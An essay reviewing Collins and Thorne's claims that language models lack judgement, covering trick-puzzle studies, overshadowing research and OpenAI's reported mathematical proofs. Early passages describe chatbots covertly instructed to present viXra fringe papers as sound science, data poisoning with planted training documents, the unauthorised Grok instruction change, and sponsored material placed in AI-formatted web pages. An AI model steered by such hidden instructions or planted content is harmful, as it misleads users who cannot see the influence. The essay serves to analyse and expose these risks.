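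The demonstration is also weaker evidence than it might seem for the theory that LLMs lack judgement because they lack socialisation. The researchers didn't alter the underlying model, which gave sound answers when it wasn't told to trust viXra. A physicist playing a crank could produce much the same text. To test whether the model could recognise fringe work for itself, the researchers could have given it the same ten papers without instructions on how to treat them. If the chatbot had then warned users about the papers, that would have shown that the instructions caused most of the problem.

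If a hospital ordered its doctors to present quack remedies as medicine, some would probably refuse or resign, and the public would find out. The altered chatbots, however, complied, and nothing on the screen would have alerted a new user.

Collins and colleagues call their work a demonstration, not a break-in, and emphasize how easy it was. They needed no access to training data, no advanced programming and little computing power. They contrast this with data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in a model's training text, and cite research in which as few as 250 planted documents compromised models of several sizes. Their own results kept the same meaning over repeated runs, and using fifteen papers instead of ten made no noticeable difference. They accept that people are unlikely to come across these particular chatbots.

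viXra's contributors may complain that fringe science sometimes turns out to be right. Collins and colleagues anticipate this and reply that readers can define "malign" however they like, because the danger is that someone could build an influence into a chatbot without the user's knowledge. This is a good answer, and it widens the idea to include a company that secretly tuned a chatbot to favour a true but contested opinion.

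### The vaccine baseline

In April 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the US health secretary, promised a huge research effort to establish the causes of autism within months and said it would examine vaccines among other factors. Scientists had already tested and rejected the idea that childhood vaccines cause autism. Collins and Thorne wanted to record LLMs' answers before the new effort could affect them. They asked a panel of models "Do vaccines cause autism?", and every one rejected a link. Their text gives the number of models as 18, but the table of answers lists 19. Many of the answers mentioned Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study, which the journal later retracted, and several cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

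Collins and Thorne planned to repeat the question over the next year or so, and they describe two ways the answers might change. Political pressure could lead companies to realign their models, or Kennedy's initiative could produce enough new writing to shift the statistics of the corpus, even if no one altered the models. They compare such interference with Lysenkoism in the Soviet Union, where the state imposed a false theory of heredity on biologists.

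Collins and Thorne acknowledge that the baseline can't show whether the original agreement came from the corpus alone or from the corpus together with human overrides. If overrides helped, the vaccine case is an example of the same control doing good. The panel is also less varied than its size suggests, since six of the 19 models came from OpenAI. Because every answer was a firm no, the test is best at detecting a dramatic reversal. If a model began to write that "some researchers disagree", that would be a large change in practice, but someone scoring only yes or no would miss it.

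In November 2025, a third way for chatbots' answers to change emerged when the CDC altered its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence. A chatbot that searches the web and treats the CDC as an authority could now find support for the opposite of its earlier answer, with no change to its weights or its corpus. Repeating the question with web search on and off would separate this effect from the others. If the answers changed only with search on, the retrieved pages would be the cause. If one company's models changed and its competitors' did not, realignment would be the likelier explanation. A gradual drift across newly trained models from every company would suggest a change in the corpus.

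### Owners, governments and advertisers

The kind of political influence that worries the Cardiff group has already affected xAI's chatbot, Grok. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic, and promised to publish its instructions in future. Users noticed within hours because the change was so clumsy. Far fewer people would have had reason to suspect anything if the new instructions had affected only questions about South Africa.

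Governments have mostly acted in the open. Chinese regulations in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and when DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, journalists found that it would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The American policy is much weaker than the Chinese one, because it sets conditions only for government contracts and companies can still sell other models to everyone else. Both sets of rules are public, but the resulting changes to a model's answers are much harder to see.

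Cardiff Metropolitan University's announcement recommends transparency and critical scrutiny. Publishing a chatbot's instructions, as xAI promised to do, would have exposed both the Grok change and the viXra chatbots. It would not reveal what a company had changed in post-training, because nobody can read a model's weights like a set of instructions. To detect those changes, outsiders need the vaccine baseline's method of asking many models the same questions at regular intervals and keeping the answers.

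Advertisers can get their material into a chatbot's answers through the pages it retrieves, without help from its developer. *Time* magazine's website has a version of Nix's article on voting errors formatted for AI agents. A block of sponsored material about a professional association for project managers appears between the headline and the story, presented as reference facts with answers to common questions. The block is labeled with the sponsor's name, but a chatbot that draws on the page could repeat the facts and omit the label.

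## Altered puzzles and technical mistakes

Puzzles are useful for studying mistakes that no owner, government or advertiser wanted, because nobody gains when a chatbot gets a riddle wrong. Collins and Thorne use them to support their claim that LLMs seem to grow cleverer mainly because people keep writing down answers. They take a famous puzzle and change a detail so that the famous answer no longer fits.

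### The Monty Hall problem with glass doors

The Monty Hall problem is named after an American game show host. A car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the others. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat and offers a switch to B. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. The first choice has a 1/3 chance of being right, and the host can always reveal a goat, so seeing one doesn't change that chance. B therefore has the remaining 2/3 chance.

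According to Ben in *How to outwit generative AI*, Colin Fraser is a data scientist at Meta who exposes the weaknesses of LLMs as a sideline. In 2023, he asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. A contestant who can see the car should choose it, but ChatGPT still recommended switching. A year or so later, it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that ChatGPT had been trained on online discussions of Fraser's puzzle, or that someone had added a correction by hand.

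Their own follow-up does not fit this explanation well. Collins made the doors opaque again but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, leaving a trail to the wrong doors. ChatGPT handled this version perfectly, although hardly anyone can have written about it. Collins and Thorne say they are still puzzled by how it did so. The simplest answer is that ChatGPT applied what it had learned about glass doors to other ways of knowing where the car is.

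### The Monty Hall problem after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne then wrote a new version in which a few survivors of the apocalypse play the Monty Hall game. A contestant picks box A, the host opens box C to show a goat, and the contestant must decide whether to switch. They gave this puzzle to 20 LLMs in the last week of April 2025, and all 20 advised switching to box B to win the car. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none suggested that it might change what the contestant wanted. Claude answered that the maths stays the same even in a world with limited resources.

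The researchers also explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people, then asked them the new question. They received 14 replies and discarded four, of which one was just "yes", one was just "no", and two disputed the original solution. The remaining ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat and needs no petrol.

For a contestant who wants a goat, the odds are reversed. Staying with box A wins one with probability 2/3, and switching to B wins one with probability 1/3. If the rules allow the contestant to take the opened box, C, choosing it guarantees a goat, and one respondent did so. Six others said to stay with A, but two of them thought A and B were equally likely to hide a goat, in which case staying would have had no advantage. The LLMs correctly calculated the odds of winning the other prize, which a survivor might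 not want.

The discarded replies make little difference, since even 10 out of 14 is far from 0 out of 20. The introduction is a bigger problem, because someone who has a puzzle explained to them and is then asked it again with an apocalypse added will naturally assume the apocalypse matters. The LLMs had no such hint. Their prompt named the Monty Hall game, in which the object is to win the car, and did not specify what the contestant wanted. Some survivors would want a car, even if only for shelter. Half of the 20 models also came from two companies, OpenAI and Google, so their answers can't be treated as 20 independent results.

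Other comparisons of people and LLMs have had similar problems. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) argues that an earlier comparison, which claimed that LLMs lag behind people in understanding simple statements, overestimated the people and underestimated the models. A fairer test of the apocalypse puzzle would give both groups the same introduction. I would still expect a thoughtful answer to mention the goat, but none of the 20 did.

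Collins and Thorne predicted that LLMs would handle the puzzle differently within a year or two if their paper was published and discussed. It was published in April 2026. But a correct prediction would not establish why LLMs had changed, because anyone who thinks they are getting better at reasoning would predict the same thing.

Unpublished variants of the apocalypse puzzle would settle whether later models solve it mainly because it has been discussed. In one variant, the prizes might be a gold bar and two bottles of water, and the contestant has been lost in a desert for three days. If later models solve the original but fail the variants, Collins and Thorne are right. If the models improve equally on both, discussion of the original can't be the main reason. Researchers could also test a new model whose training text ends before the puzzle appeared, with web search turned off.

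### Overshadowing

Too much discussion of a puzzle can also lead to wrong answers. Collins and Thorne take two examples from the writer Nikhil Anand, who tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shares a box with a radioactive substance that may trigger its death. Anand changed the puzzle so that the cat was already dead when it was put in the box, then asked for the probability that it would be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50 per cent.

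The other example comes from an old puzzle about a farmer who must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. The solution takes seven crossings because the goat has to come back once. Anand reduced the puzzle to a farmer, a goat and a boat that holds them both. They can cross together in one trip, but GPT-4o had the farmer drop off the goat, go back and continue from there. Mind Matters (2025) describes a similar failure with a two-door Monty Hall problem. The host has shown a goat behind door 2, so the car must be behind door 1, yet ChatGPT began to analyse the probabilities.

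Collins and Thorne call failures like these "overshadowing", and add that one could describe the answers to the apocalypse puzzle the same way. This makes their theory harder to test. It predicts failure on the apocalypse puzzle both because the puzzle is new, so too little has been written about it, and because it is a variant of one of the most discussed puzzles in the world.

They borrow the term from machine learning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* for cases where one condition in a question suppresses another, and found that this happens even when every statement in the training text is true. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea because "North Korea" had overwhelmed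 "singer".

To measure the effect, they use pairs of statements that share most of their words. Call the shared words X. Adding the words a gives a common statement with the answer Y_a, and adding the words b gives a rarer one with the answer Y_b. In Anand's question, X is everything about the cat, the box and the isotope, b is the word "dead", and Y_a is 50 per cent. The relative hallucination rate is

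R = p(Y_a | X with b) / p(Y_a | X with a).

If R is 0, the model never gives the common answer to the rarer question, and if R is 1, its answers don't reflect the difference between the two questions.

The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial data and found that R rises with the logarithm of the common statement's relative popularity:

R = α log(P/P_c),

where P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rarer ones, and α and P_c are constants. Each doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 does as much damage as going from 50:1 to 100:1. R rises in the same way with relative length, which is the length of X and b together divided by the length of b. "Dead" is one word in a question of 29, so by this measure it was very easy to overlook.

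Zhang and colleagues also found more overshadowing in larger models, but this doesn't necessarily mean that LLMs get worse at altered puzzles as they grow. Their artificial data consisted of randomly chosen tokens, so a model could only memorize answers and had nothing to reason about. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) traces the effect to competing pathways through the network's attention heads, the parts that control how much each earlier word influences the next prediction.

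Collins and Thorne also connect overshadowing with shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a pattern that usually works. For example, an image classifier trained on photos in which cows usually stand on grass may identify cows by the grass and fail to recognise one on a beach.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy suggests that a lack of information is often not the problem. Their software hides words in the question to find the ones the model gives too little weight, then increases their influence over the answer. This improved factual accuracy by 27.9 per cent on their own overshadowing test without further training, so the model must already have contained much of the rarer knowledge.

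### Easier puzzles, worse answers

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues used Fraser's method in a larger test, *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), with 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Leading models from late 2024 and early 2025 solved nearly all the originals but did much worse than people on the altered versions, often reciting the standard solution to the original puzzle.

That alone doesn't show whether the models couldn't solve the altered puzzles or were misled by the resemblance. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. One of their puzzles concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the task is to decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts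 by 1 and raises the third by 2, which has the same effect on all three remainders after division by 3. The remainders start out different from one another, so they stay different, whereas a single-coloured island would have two counts of zero and therefore two equal remainders.

Malek and colleagues then changed 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 did answer that this was possible, but it got there by working through the remainders and never noticed the obvious pairing. Finally, the researchers had models rewrite the easy puzzles in a different setting, with football fans in place of chameleons, and checked the results. These are the percentages of correct answers on 64 puzzles:

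| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| OpenAI o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| OpenAI o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model the researchers tested did better when the easy puzzle no longer resembled the famous one, which is strong evidence for overshadowing. The results fit less well with the claim that LLMs improve because the corpus does. The researchers had written the easy versions themselves, so the answers were not online. Yet on the full set of 97, GPT-4o solved 19.6 per cent of the easy versions and o3, released about a year later, solved 74.2 per cent. Fraser and others had been posting trick questions of this kind, and o3 may have learned from them to watch for small changes. Even so, that would be a general lesson, which Collins and Thorne's explanation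 does not obviously account for.

They offer this explanation for only some improvements, and it may well be right about the glass doors. But o3 was also one of the 20 models that advised the survivor to switch, so a model can be good at simplified puzzles and still fail to question what the contestant wants.

### Altered puzzles in 2026

*The Riddle Riddle*, a Princeton study by Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), provides the clearest recent evidence for Collins and Thorne. The researchers removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine LLMs averaged 84.9 per cent on the originals and 50.7 per cent on the altered riddles, while a hundred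 people scored 50.5 per cent on the originals and 80.5 per cent on the altered riddles.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked it to continue. Models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the more likely it was to fail the altered version. One would expect this pattern if the answers came from their training data.

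Some of the altered riddles are strange enough that a reader might reasonably suspect a trick. One describes a girl holding an open book and reading it, then asks how she is using it. People mostly coped with this, but among the nine models only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised when a plain answer would do. All nine ran without extended reasoning, so the averages probably understate what some of them could do.

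Step-by-step reasoning helped in a study from Florence. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models, each with and without such reasoning. The models averaged 96 per cent on textbook probability problems but only 59 per cent on 20 counterintuitive ones. The best score on the counterintuitive problems was 84 per cent, by ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning.

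One of the 20 is a close relative of the apocalypse puzzle. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who will pay to get it back. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors at random from those that hide a sheep, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. There are three cases, equally likely at the start:

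- The contestant's door hides the billionaire's sheep. The host is certain to show the ordinary one.
- The contestant's door hides the ordinary sheep. The host cannot show it, so what the contestant has seen rules this case out.
- The contestant's door hides the car. The host shows the ordinary sheep half the time.

The chance that the contestant already has the right sheep is therefore 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3, so the contestant should not switch. Several models recommended switching. This prompt stated the contestant's goal, so an unclear goal can't explain the mistake. Some models probably recognised the Monty Hall problem and gave its usual answer.

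*GIM* (2026) also changes the river puzzle. A person weighing 60 kg has a raft that holds 70 kg. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, and the cabbage weighs 1 kg. A dove also weighs 1 kg, but takes 5 kg off the load while the traveller holds it. The traveller can take the goat and the dove across, return with the dove, then bring the wolf, the cabbage and the dove in a final load of 67 kg. This takes three crossings instead of the original seven. Four leading models at their highest reasoning settings averaged 0.796 out of 1, whereas a puzzle with only one farmer and one goat had confused GPT-4o.

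Anthropic's Claude Fable was the top model in 2026 on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions that includes trick questions. It scored 81.9 per cent, while nine people without special training averaged 83.7 per cent. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. Some LLMs still fail altered puzzles, but these puzzles no longer clearly separate the best models from people.

### The car wash

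The best-known trick question of 2026, which doesn't alter a famous puzzle, asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked the leading chatbots this question, and they all recommended walking.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes how distance affected seven models' answers. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. Distance should make no difference for the car wash, but the models' preference for walking depended on it in both cases. The need for the car only lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount. The models treated a strict requirement as one consideration among several,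 and six of the seven preferred walking at 100 metres.

Too little training data is a poor explanation for this, because changing the instructions can be enough to correct it, without any further training. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the bare question 20 times, and it was wrong every time. When Jo told the same model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85 per cent of the time. However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with these instructions alone, but at most 30 per cent of the time when they were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products.

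Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a benchmark of 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. The researchers kept the questions that had made a model fail, so this figure is a poor guide to everyday use. Some models noticed a problem but complied anyway. When the researchers asked about the problem without the distracting task, these models could often supply the missing common sense.

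This control, which the neutron star test lacked, is evidence that the models had acquired the relevant knowledge. The tempting answer probably still comes from the training corpus, since people often advise one another to walk short distances. But the corpus explains why the models make this particular mistake better than it explains why they fail to catch it.

### Counting letters and doing sums

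*More problems of large language models* lists simple technical mistakes among the failures caused mainly by the source of information. Counting letters is a good test of that claim. For a long time, many LLMs could not correctly count the r's in "strawberry". An LLM receives the word as one or more tokens, perhaps "straw" and "berry", each represented by a number that doesn't show the letters inside. It has to learn the spelling from text that happens to spell the word out.

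Malek and colleagues asked models to count a given word or letter in passages of at least 50 words, with five attempts at each problem. GPT-4o counted the word correctly at least once in every word problem, but the letter in only 15 per cent of letter problems. For DeepSeek's R1, the figures were 95 per cent for words and 5 per cent for letters. Part of the gap may arise because letters occur more often than most words, so there is more to count, but the researchers attribute it largely to tokens, and I think they are right. A fluent English speaker who had never learned to read would also have trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", despite having been socialised normally, while a one-line computer program can do it easily.

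OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, solved all of these letter-counting problems. An agent can also overcome the difficulty by writing a program to count the letters.

LLMs have more mixed results in arithmetic, and some have ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Their training text may be the cause, because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, just as section 9.11 of a manual comes after section 9.9. A model that has learned both ways of ordering numbers may use the wrong one.

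LLMs have a different weakness in long calculations. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, and its chance of completing 100 is 37 per cent. Malek and colleagues found this kind of decline when they asked models which of four options made a logical formula true. On one set of formulas, o1 got all of the shallowest right but only 35 per cent of the deepest, where guessing would get 25 per cent. People also make mistakes in long calculations. More contact with other people wouldn't help them much, but paper and calculators do, and a calculator helps an LLM for the same reason.

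The corpus does have some influence on calculation. For *MemoReason* (2026), researchers replaced familiar names in documents with invented ones and asked nine models to reason from the text. On questions that required arithmetic, six did significantly worse, by 4.7 to 7.2 per cent. Unfamiliar names do not make the arithmetic harder, so these models were getting some help from their training data.

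## New knowledge and AI discoveries

Research is a demanding test of Collins and Thorne's view that LLMs seem to grow cleverer largely because people write down solutions. Unlike the answer to a riddle or a sum, the answer to a research question isn't yet known to anyone, so an LLM can't have picked it up from its corpus. Collins and Thorne base their expectations about research on a model of how scientists make knowledge, which they set out in the *Synthese* paper.

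### From talk to print

In the model, new ideas come from brilliance, chance or eccentricity, and most are useless. An idea becomes science only if it survives argument in a small community of experts. Much of this argument takes place in speech, which for Collins and Thorne includes emails and texts between people who already know one another in person. As the argument goes on, disagreement shrinks, the experts put some of their tacit knowledge into words, as happened with the TEA laser, and the idea becomes established in print.

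Collins and Thorne think most published papers have hardly any readers apart from the people who wrote them. Publication still matters because peer-reviewed journals help mark out who belongs to the body of experts in which the few influential ideas develop.

Collins and Thorne call the process of reaching agreement normal science, a term from the historian Thomas Kuhn. Despite its name, their version includes adventurous proposals and sharp disputes. Most of the losers in a dispute see "which way the wind is blowing" and join the majority. Those who refuse may form a fringe science with its own journals, as opponents of relativity did, hoping that a scientific revolution will one day vindicate them.

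A few fields are hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so fully on assumptions and procedures that a student has absorbed them all by the end of a PhD. Progress consists of solving many set puzzles, and only time and resources limit it. Researchers don't need to be especially creative or to persuade their colleagues. Collins and Thorne give molecular biology as their example and see no reason why machines that win games with fixed rules shouldn't contribute to such research.

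They expect much less from machines in sciences that guide public policy. Someone studying Covid lockdowns has to consider whether people will comply, how school closures will affect children, and how the economy will fare years later. These judgements vary with moral codes and social circumstances, about which an LLM has only the information that happens to be in its corpus.

Collins and Thorne conclude from the model that LLMs can't tell a promising new idea from a fringe one until the experts' verdict appears in writing, because LLMs can't take part in experts' conversations. They also conclude that LLMs fail as soon as people ask kinds of question that nobody has discussed in print, and that computers can add to knowledge only in fields close to hypernormal. They call claims that LLMs have reached PhD level "craziness", since LLMs match doctoral students at searching the literature but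 not at original thought.

Collins and Thorne compare hypernormal science with the region where overshadowing occurs, because writers agree overwhelmingly in both. Under their model, machines should therefore do well in such fields, but LLMs should also be prone to repeat the standard approach. In mathematics, a famous open problem that decades of papers have attacked in similar ways would be a good test of which effect is stronger.

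### The local smoothing conjecture

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. It concerns how sharply waves can focus. If a ripple starts as a ring, part of it travels inwards and piles up at the centre, where it briefly rises much higher than it was at first.

Mathematicians measure such peaks with the Lᵖ norm. They raise the size of the wave at each point to the power p, add up the results over all of space, and take the pth root. A larger p gives more weight to tall, narrow peaks. In n dimensions, when p is at least 2, focusing can increase the norm of a wave of frequency R at a single moment by a factor of about

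R^((n − 1)(1/2 − 1/p)).

But a focused wave soon spreads out again, so its average over a stretch of time should be smaller. Sogge conjectured that in n dimensions, averaging removes a factor of almost R^(1/p) once p reaches 2n/(n − 1). In three dimensions this threshold is p = 3. The factor at a single moment is R^(1/3), and averaging removes almost all of it. Ignoring constants, if R is a million, the proof replaces R^(1/3), which is 100, with (log R)^(2/3), which is about 6.

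In *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, Wang (2026) explains the argument to specialists and recounts earlier progress. Larry Guth and colleagues had already settled the two-dimensional case. In three dimensions, Jean Bourgain and Ciprian Demeter obtained the full gain for p of at least 4, and later mathematicians lowered that bound to 10/3. OpenAI's proof lowers it to 3 and reaches the corresponding threshold in every other dimension.

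Much of the earlier work goes back to Thomas Wolff, who split a wave into narrow beams by direction and used a technique called induction on scales. This technique carries an estimate from one level of detail to the next through a series of inequalities, each of which can lose information about how the beams cancel. For example, if two waves have heights 1 and −1 at some point, the square of their sum is 0, but the sum of their squares is 2, and the cancellation can't be recovered from the squares alone.

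OpenAI's proof filters the wave by direction but adds the pieces before squaring them. It uses the result to build a quantity that obeys an exact conservation law, so the calculation preserves the cancellation. Wang calls this the "coherent energy" method. To control the peaks, the proof then solves a Monge–Ampère equation, which prescribes the determinant of a table of a function's second derivatives. The table here uses quaternions, which are numbers with four components.

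The threshold in the conjecture comes from this equation. Where the squared wave has local size μ, the solution has a depth of about μ^(1/(n − 1)). Multiplying the depth by μ gives μ^(n/(n − 1)), which is μ^(3/2) in three dimensions. Since μ is the square of the wave's height, μ^(3/2) is the height cubed. This gives p = 3, the power required for Sogge's conjecture.

Several ingredients of OpenAI's proof had precedents. Wang points to an inequality by Denis Serre, whose proof combines a conservation law with a Monge–Ampère equation in ordinary real numbers. Other mathematicians had analysed waves using imaginary displacements, which do the filtering in OpenAI's proof. OpenAI's proof was new in combining such ideas in quaternionic form and applying them to a problem that specialists had approached differently. Wang wrote for harmonic analysts who might never have seen the quaternionic equation.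 The model was evidently not trapped by the dominant literature here, since overshadowing would have led it to produce yet another induction on scales.

The theorem also settles other famous conjectures, because mathematicians had already shown that they follow from local smoothing. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a region can be if a needle can fit inside it pointing in any direction.

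### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two n × n matrices by the method taught in school takes n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting larger matrices into blocks and applying his method at every level reduces the number of multiplications to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach.

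Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives 2.371177 as the best upper bound on ω from the "laser method", which researchers had refined for decades. At that bound, doubling n multiplies the work by about 5.17. The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, so ω can't be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In October, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, which lowers the factor to about 4.76.

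The proof doesn't use the laser method. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) traces its starting point to the multiplication of polynomials, expressions such as 2 + 3x. The product of two polynomials with a and b coefficients has a + b − 1 coefficients, so that many sample values are enough to determine it. Multiplying two polynomials with two coefficients each therefore takes three multiplications instead of four. Multiplying a polynomial by a single number is also the simplest case of multiplying matrices, so a saving on polynomials can carry over to matrices.

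OpenAI's main device gets three products out of one multiplication. A long polynomial does two smaller jobs with the coefficients at its ends, and the gap between them has room for a third. Pass extended this to c + 2 products from c multiplications, in a form that is easier to follow. Suppose the task is to multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, and so on up to P₍c₊₁₎. Multiply A instead by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, and so on. Shift each result one place further than the last and add them all up. Everything in the middle cancels, leaving

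AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c₊₁₎.

The factor zᶜ shifts the last product far enough that the two don't overlap. AP₁ can then be read off, and the differences give the other products one by one. The empty places between the two ends can hold part of an additional product. Multiplying that part by a vanishingly small ε keeps it from disturbing the rest, and dividing by ε afterwards recovers it.

The price is that the polynomials get slightly longer. Pass shows that repeating the procedure can achieve any exponent above

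(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This is about 2.261 when c is 100 and 2.251 when c is 1,000. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the limit is 3/2 × 3/2, or 9/4.

On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, along with a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the argument supposes some algorithm beats 9/4. Such an algorithm could repeatedly compress a certain kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and repeated compression would take them below it. This is impossible, so ω is exactly 9/4.

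This result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs repeat what people have written. Published opinion leaned towards 2. A system that reproduced the prevailing opinion would have kept looking for faster algorithms and had no reason to prove that they don't exist.

### What people contributed to the proofs

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems posed by people and released 372 results in early October. OpenAI classed about 234 of these (63 per cent) as full solutions, which is 6 per cent of the problems posed. Each took three hours of computing on average, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, which a fast machine might find by trying one case after another. Most of the others were general proofs. OpenAI published its prompts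 for just ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received for the rest.

General-purpose reasoning models can make discoveries too. Earlier in the year, OpenAI tried one on a collection of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it disproved his conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians outside the company checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. By August, the disproof had inspired further research, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

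In other cases a person did much more. *On the Bourgain-Rudnick eigenfunction restriction conjecture in four dimensions* (2026) is by a mathematician who had been interested in the problem since 2020. Starting from an approach that had failed, the mathematician had a long exchange with ChatGPT, guided it towards more efficient arguments, then simplified the resulting proof and wrote it up. This fits Collins and Thorne's picture of a clever tool used by experts far better than OpenAI's mass release does.

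OpenAI's proof of the 9/4 bound showed that fast algorithms exist but did not give one. After the October release, Pass supplied an explicit algorithm, as did the computer scientist Amir Shpilka in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). Amanov and colleagues extended the bound to other number systems and showed that its ingredients cannot yield a bound below 9/4. None of this speeds up real computers, because the hidden constants in Pass's algorithm are enormous.

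These ideas began as text and experts discussed them afterwards, which reverses the order in Collins and Thorne's model. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to work through them. Wang's note serves the same purpose, and Wang used ChatGPT and Claude to expand its explanations.

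The mathematician Sophie Huiberts thinks this leaves others to do work that OpenAI owes them. In *Community and Company*, Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new, credit earlier ideas and look after the literature, and accuses OpenAI of doing the opposite. If Huiberts is right, mathematics does need a community to remain intelligible, but it doesn't follow that a community has to find the proofs.

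In *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (2026), published in Research Communities by Springer Nature, the doctoral student Angjelin Hila describes computer-checked proofs as the sharpest case of reliable knowledge that people no longer need to understand to use. A proof checker does the job that Collins and Thorne give to argument among experts, at least when the only question is whether a theorem is true.

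### Collins's reply

Collins answered the claims about AI discovery in his IAI article of September 2026, a few days after OpenAI reported that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. He accepts that computers make discoveries when they work in a "closed space", one with clean data, models or fixed rules. Some of these discoveries are beyond people, who lack a computer's speed and endurance. His examples include chess, Go, mathematical problems and protein folding.

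Much of science isn't closed in this way. Collins recalls BACON, a program that its supporters in the 1980s credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Its users gave it data that already fitted the laws, and it found the pattern. Kepler had the harder task of deciding what to look for, what to manipulate and what counted as a result. According to the article's introduction, scientists facing unforeseen problems also have to invent new language to describe them, and they do so as members of a community.

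The *Synthese* paper had already made an exception for fields close to hypernormal science, so the article is not simply a retreat from it, but it does change the test. The earlier test was whether people had discussed a kind of question in writing, and the new one is whether the space is closed. Both tests predict failure on the apocalypse puzzle, which was new and depended on what survivors value. For an unpublished puzzle with complete rules, such as the raft puzzle with weights and a dove, the earlier test predicts failure, but under the later one a model could succeed.

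Local smoothing is different because specialists had discussed the question for 35 years and only the answer was missing. Its proof doesn't strictly contradict the claim that LLMs fail on new kinds of question, but it does contradict the claim that they reach doctoral level only in searching the literature. A student who had produced either of OpenAI's proofs would have earned a doctorate for original thought, even if they had drawn on existing literature.

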